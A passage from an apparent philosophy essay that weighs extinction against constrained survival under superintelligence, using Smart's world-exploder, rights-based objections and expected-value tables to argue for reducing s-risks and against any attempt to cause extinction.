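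Preferring not to build superintelligence is different from preferring extinction to life under it, because people who don't build it can go on living and governing themselves. Suppose a free future without superintelligence is worth 50 and extinction 0. Someone who values constrained survival at 20 and someone who values it at −20 would both rather not build a system that takes control. Both could sign the statement, though only the first thinks constrained survival is better than extinction.

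## What may be done if survival would be worse

Someone can be convinced that a constrained future would be worse than extinction and still not know what to do about it. A doctor may believe that a patient's last months will be worse than death. That gives her a reason to respect his refusal of treatment, but it doesn't entitle her to kill him if he wants to live. For humanity as a whole, the same judgement bears on four separate decisions:

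- whether anyone may kill a population living under constraint
- whether anyone may let such a population die out when they could rescue it
- whether people under constraint may end their line by having no children
- whether people today should work first on preventing extinction or on preventing constraint

### Smart's world-exploder

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. People now alive would suffer at least a little before they died naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use the weapon. Smart called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought the act would plainly be wicked.

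Popper's other principles, that people should resist tyranny and tolerate the tolerant, might forbid the ruler from destroying the world. Smart replied that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there is no long run if the world is destroyed. This reply seems inadequate, because tyranny may also wrong people in ways that don't depend on later misery, as Pettit thinks the kind master does.

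Smart thought that ordinary utilitarianism could explain the wickedness better, since the weapon would also destroy a great deal of happiness. That is true of the standard example, which is worth +5.9 trillion on the total view. But if unbearable time made up 5% of the total instead of 1%, at the expense of good time, the sum would be −2.5 trillion, and the total view too would require the ruler to use the weapon.

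Knutsson (2019) argues in *The world destruction argument* that ordinary utilitarians face an even more awkward case, in which someone can kill everybody and replace them with happier beings. Suppose the rulers in the standard example could painlessly replace their billion subjects with a billion others who averaged +0.60 a year instead of +0.59. Over 10,000 years the total would be 100 billion units higher, so the total view would require the killing. It would even require killing everyone in a paradise without suffering if the replacements would be slightly happier, which strict negative utilitarianism would not require.

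Knutsson finds the total view's implications the more objectionable of the two. Killing seems least bad when it prevents something terrible, as when a vet puts down an animal in agony or a police officer shoots a would-be murderer. Killing people to replace them with happier ones lacks this justification. But these examples give limited support to killing by Smart's ruler, because most of the ruler's victims would be neither in agony, like the animal, nor a danger to others, like the would-be murderer.

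Whether the total view and strict negative utilitarianism are equally open to the objection depends on what someone finds wicked about the ruler. If the wrong is killing billions of people who want to live, the total view is no better, because it also accepts their deaths whenever that makes the sum of wellbeing higher. The total view has an advantage if the wrong is the loss of so much happiness. On that view, a ruler with the weapon but no replacements should leave the free future alone, while on strict negative utilitarianism the ruler should destroy it. Knutsson objects that nobody has explained how to count the situations in which each theory requires killing, but one can compare two theories on a single case without counting. The complaint about lost happiness isn't really about killing, though, since a peaceful extinction would lose just as much.

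A weighted view that considers only consequences is open to both objections. With suffering weighted by a factor of 5, it would require the ruler in the standard example to destroy the population if the only alternative were to change nothing. It would also require replacing a happy population with a slightly happier one.

### Rights, mistakes and enemies

Knutsson and Vinding point out that many suffering-focused views don't judge acts by their consequences alone. Some put reducing suffering first but also recognise rights that protect people's lives and autonomy, and Häyry's theory forbids imposing extinction on people who want to live.

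A right of this kind acts as a side constraint, a limit on what a person may do even to bring about a better outcome. Many philosophers think side constraints can be overridden when enough is at stake. In the concentrated variant, killing a billion people would prevent about 1.3 billion tortured lives, or 1.3 for each person killed. People who think it wrong to kill one person to save five will probably find that ratio too low, although a life of agony is worse than an early death. If humanity remained constrained for a million years, the ratio would be 133 to one, which might be enough to override a right that is not absolute. An absolute right would rule out killing the 99% even if that were the only way to end the agony.

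Killing everyone would rarely be the only way to prevent a survival worse than extinction. The people able to do it would most likely be the rulers, who could lift the constraint instead. On the weighted view with a factor of 5, freeing people scores +7.85 trillion and killing them painlessly scores 0. Strict negative utilitarianism is unusual in implying that it would still be better for the rulers to kill them.

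Even a strict negative utilitarian who recognises no rights has practical reasons not to try to cause extinction. Smart's weapon can't fail, but a real attempt could, and the survivors might be worse off. If a failed attempt led the rulers to govern more harshly, so that the unbearable share of people's time rose from 1% to 3%, suffering over the 10,000 years would rise from 3 trillion units to 7 trillion. Success would prevent 3 trillion units and failure would add 4 trillion, so the attempt would reduce expected suffering only if its chance of success were above 57%. Against a power able to rule everyone for ten thousand years, the real chance would be close to zero.

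People who tried to bring about extinction would also make enemies of almost everybody, including those who would otherwise help them reduce extreme suffering. The conflict could produce the cruelty they wanted to prevent, and they would discredit others who care about suffering. Norms against violence protect people from some of the worst things that can happen to them, so anyone concerned with suffering has a reason to keep those norms strong. Most of the people Torres calls pro-extinctionists also accept these norms.

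Knutsson also argues, more speculatively, that if the universe is very large, many other agents probably face similar choices. One agent's decision is some evidence of how similar agents decide, so someone who kills everyone to further their own values should expect more agents elsewhere to do things that this person would abhor.

Some utilitarians conclude that good people should follow firm rules against killing, without even calculating whether breaking them would do more good. Knutsson doubts that this answers Smart. A rule of thumb doesn't change which act is right on the theory, and a dictator with power over vast numbers of lives might do more good by being ready to break it. The practical reasons against killing are strong in any situation people are likely to face, but explaining why it would be wrong to use a weapon that never fails and leaves nobody alive to fight requires something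 else, such as a right not to be killed.

### Letting people die out

*Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026) separates the value of extinction itself from the value of the process that leads to it. Akova judges the process by how much suffering it involves, whether anyone designed it, whether it is reversible, whether people consent to it and whether the decision was legitimate. The table shows four of Akova's scenarios, none of them reversible.

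| Scenario | Suffering | Consent | Design | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid strikes after it is too late to stop it | High | No | No | Not applicable |
| A small group painlessly kills everyone, including itself | None | No | Yes | No |
| The few people left in the world choose sterilisation | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People with a grim future agree to die painlessly | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

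Smart's ruler is much like the small group. The killing is painless, but nobody else agreed to it and the ruler had no authority to decide it. Those two facts explain much of what seems wicked about the act, without appealing to lost happiness.

In Akova's asteroid scenario, the question of legitimacy doesn't arise because nobody can do anything. Suppose instead that an asteroid is heading for a population under constraint and the rulers could deflect it. Letting it strike would then be a decision, and one can ask who had the right to make it. People would die in fear and pain without having agreed to it. Even someone who thinks letting people die is less bad than killing them could call this a terrible wrong.

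The best case for declining the rescue concerns people who are not yet born. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that exposing people to a risk of extreme suffering is especially hard to justify when they haven't consented and someone else benefits, and harder still if the benefit doesn't reduce anything bad. A driver may put pedestrians at slightly greater risk to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not to make someone else's pleasure more intense.

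Like the drive to hospital, rescuing the constrained population prevents deaths, in this case a billion. But in the concentrated variant it also allows the birth of about 1.3 billion people who will suffer unbearably all their lives and gain nothing from the rescue. Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of large-scale severe suffering.

Applied strictly, this could mean leaving a billion people to die, though Knutsson also counts each death as a possible disaster for the person who dies. The two concerns needn't conflict, because rescuing people doesn't determine whether they will have children. The rulers could deflect the asteroid and then treat the disease or stop the persecution that makes the 1% suffer. Letting everyone die would be a very crude way to prevent some of the births that might follow. It would be easier to defend if people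 had freely asked not to be rescued, but a majority couldn't ask this for those who wanted to live.

### Having no children

Vinding (2022), in *A thought experiment that questions the moral importance of creating happy lives*, notes that people may object to extinction because it frustrates preferences, violates consent or involves lethal violence. These objections would not apply if everyone freely chose to have no children and lived out their lives.

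In Akova's scenario, ecological collapse has left only a small population. Its members agree that their future will be bad, and they all join a painless death programme. Akova suggests that preventing this might be wrong, and that stopping an extinction people have asked for is paternalistic. The argument is stronger when people have no children, because nobody has to die early.

Agreement would be much harder to reach in a population of a billion. If 99% had no children, the remaining 1% would number ten million, and at 1% growth a year their descendants would reach a billion after about 460 years. The majority could prevent this only by force, and the extinction would then not be voluntary.

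The rulers might also want their subjects gone. If they withheld medicine until people despaired of raising children, people's consent to having none would count for little. Forcing them to reproduce would not remedy this. Those who doubt that the consent is genuine can try to remove whatever makes the future look grim, which overrides nobody's wishes except perhaps the rulers'.

A child's lack of consent counts more against starting constrained lives than against voluntary extinction. A couple who have no children need only their own consent, because a child who never exists has no will to override, but a child born under constraint has to live with what others decided. Lack of consent can't be decisive, though, because no child consents to being born. If it were, it would also rule out having children in freedom.

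The kind of risk must also matter. If an untreatable disease causes the agony in the concentrated variant, each child has a 1% chance of a tortured life, and the good lives of the other 99% do not compensate those who suffer it. In the spread variant, each child has good years as well as the unbearable months.

Children who are already alive also have a claim in this decision. With 75-year lives, about 240 million people in a steady population of a billion are under eighteen. If the adults had everyone sterilised, these children would lose a choice they had never been old enough to make, and they would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. If the adults only stopped having children themselves, the young could decide differently later. People can still avoid extinction as long as some of them can have children. One generation may therefore make this choice for itself, provided it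 leaves the next free to choose otherwise.

### Which risk to reduce first

Leading suffering-focused writers advise against promoting extinction. Vinding (2015) argues in *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering* that humanity must engage with the world to minimise suffering, and can't do so by opting out. Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, recommend improving the overall quality of the future instead of focusing only on making sure there is one. Knutsson lists measures from the literature on s-risks, including better international cooperation, avoiding arms races in AI, and keeping sadistic or ruthless people out of power.

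By the earlier figures, replacing constrained survival with a free future of the same size and length would prevent 87% as much suffering as painless extinction would. Strict negative utilitarians would get most of what they want, and people with very different values could support the change too. This calculation fails if free people become far more numerous or spread suffering through space, which helps explain why suffering-focused writers pay so much attention to s-risks.

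Vinding's advice to engage with the world depends on people having some power to change it. People today have that power, but people under lasting constraint could do little about suffering beyond their own communities. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has reason to act before a constraint begins.

Lasting constraint also weakens a common argument for preventing extinction first, that survival would let later generations correct today's moral mistakes. People with no say over their collective affairs might discover those mistakes but be unable to correct them.

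Some writers who are not suffering-focused also argue for improving the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and the division of resources could become fixed this century and shape civilisation indefinitely. If so, work on the quality of the future could have effects as lasting as those of work on survival.

Some measures would reduce both risks. An AI takeover could lead to extinction or constrained survival, so making a takeover less likely reduces the chance of each. Other measures would reduce one risk but increase the other. For example, persuading an AI that had already taken control to spare humans would turn a possible extinction into constrained survival. This would be an improvement according to the total view, but not according to strict negative utilitarianism.

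### Choosing while unsure

Suppose a donor can't decide between the total view and strict negative utilitarianism, and can pay for one of three equally expensive measures. Each moves one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another. The table shows the change in expected value in billions of units, using the earlier figures and leaving out the suffering of dying. It includes the weighted view for comparison.

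| Effect of the measure | Total view | Strict negative utilitarianism | Weighted view, factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free future instead of extinction | +94 | −4 | +79 |
| A free future instead of constraint | +35 | +26 | +140 |
| Extinction instead of constraint | −59 | +30 | +61 |

Preventing constraint in favour of freedom is the only option that improves the outcome according to all three views, but it isn't necessarily the best choice. If the donor finds the total view and strict negative utilitarianism equally plausible and averages their scores, preventing extinction scores 45 and preventing constraint scores 31. Preventing constraint scores higher only if the donor is more than about 66% confident in strict negative utilitarianism. Replacing constraint with extinction would require about 96% confidence in that view to score highest, even before counting the objections to killing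 people or letting them die.

Averaging this way gives the total view more influence, because it counts happiness as well as suffering, so outcomes differ more in value on that view. The donor could instead give the two views equal influence by scoring each view's worst measure 0 and its best 1. Preventing constraint then averages about 0.75, and the other two measures average 0.5. Philosophers disagree about how to compare moral theories, and the result here depends on the method used.

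A donor who wants something that both views support can still choose to prevent constraint. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly presents reducing s-risks as common ground for people with different moral views.

If nobody can prevent the constraint, both views still support making it less terrible. Turning half of the unbearable time in the standard example into good time would be worth 1 trillion units under strict negative utilitarianism and 1.05 trillion under the total view. Turning all of it into good time would raise the weighted view's score from −0.61 to +0.40 per person-year, making survival better than extinction on that view.
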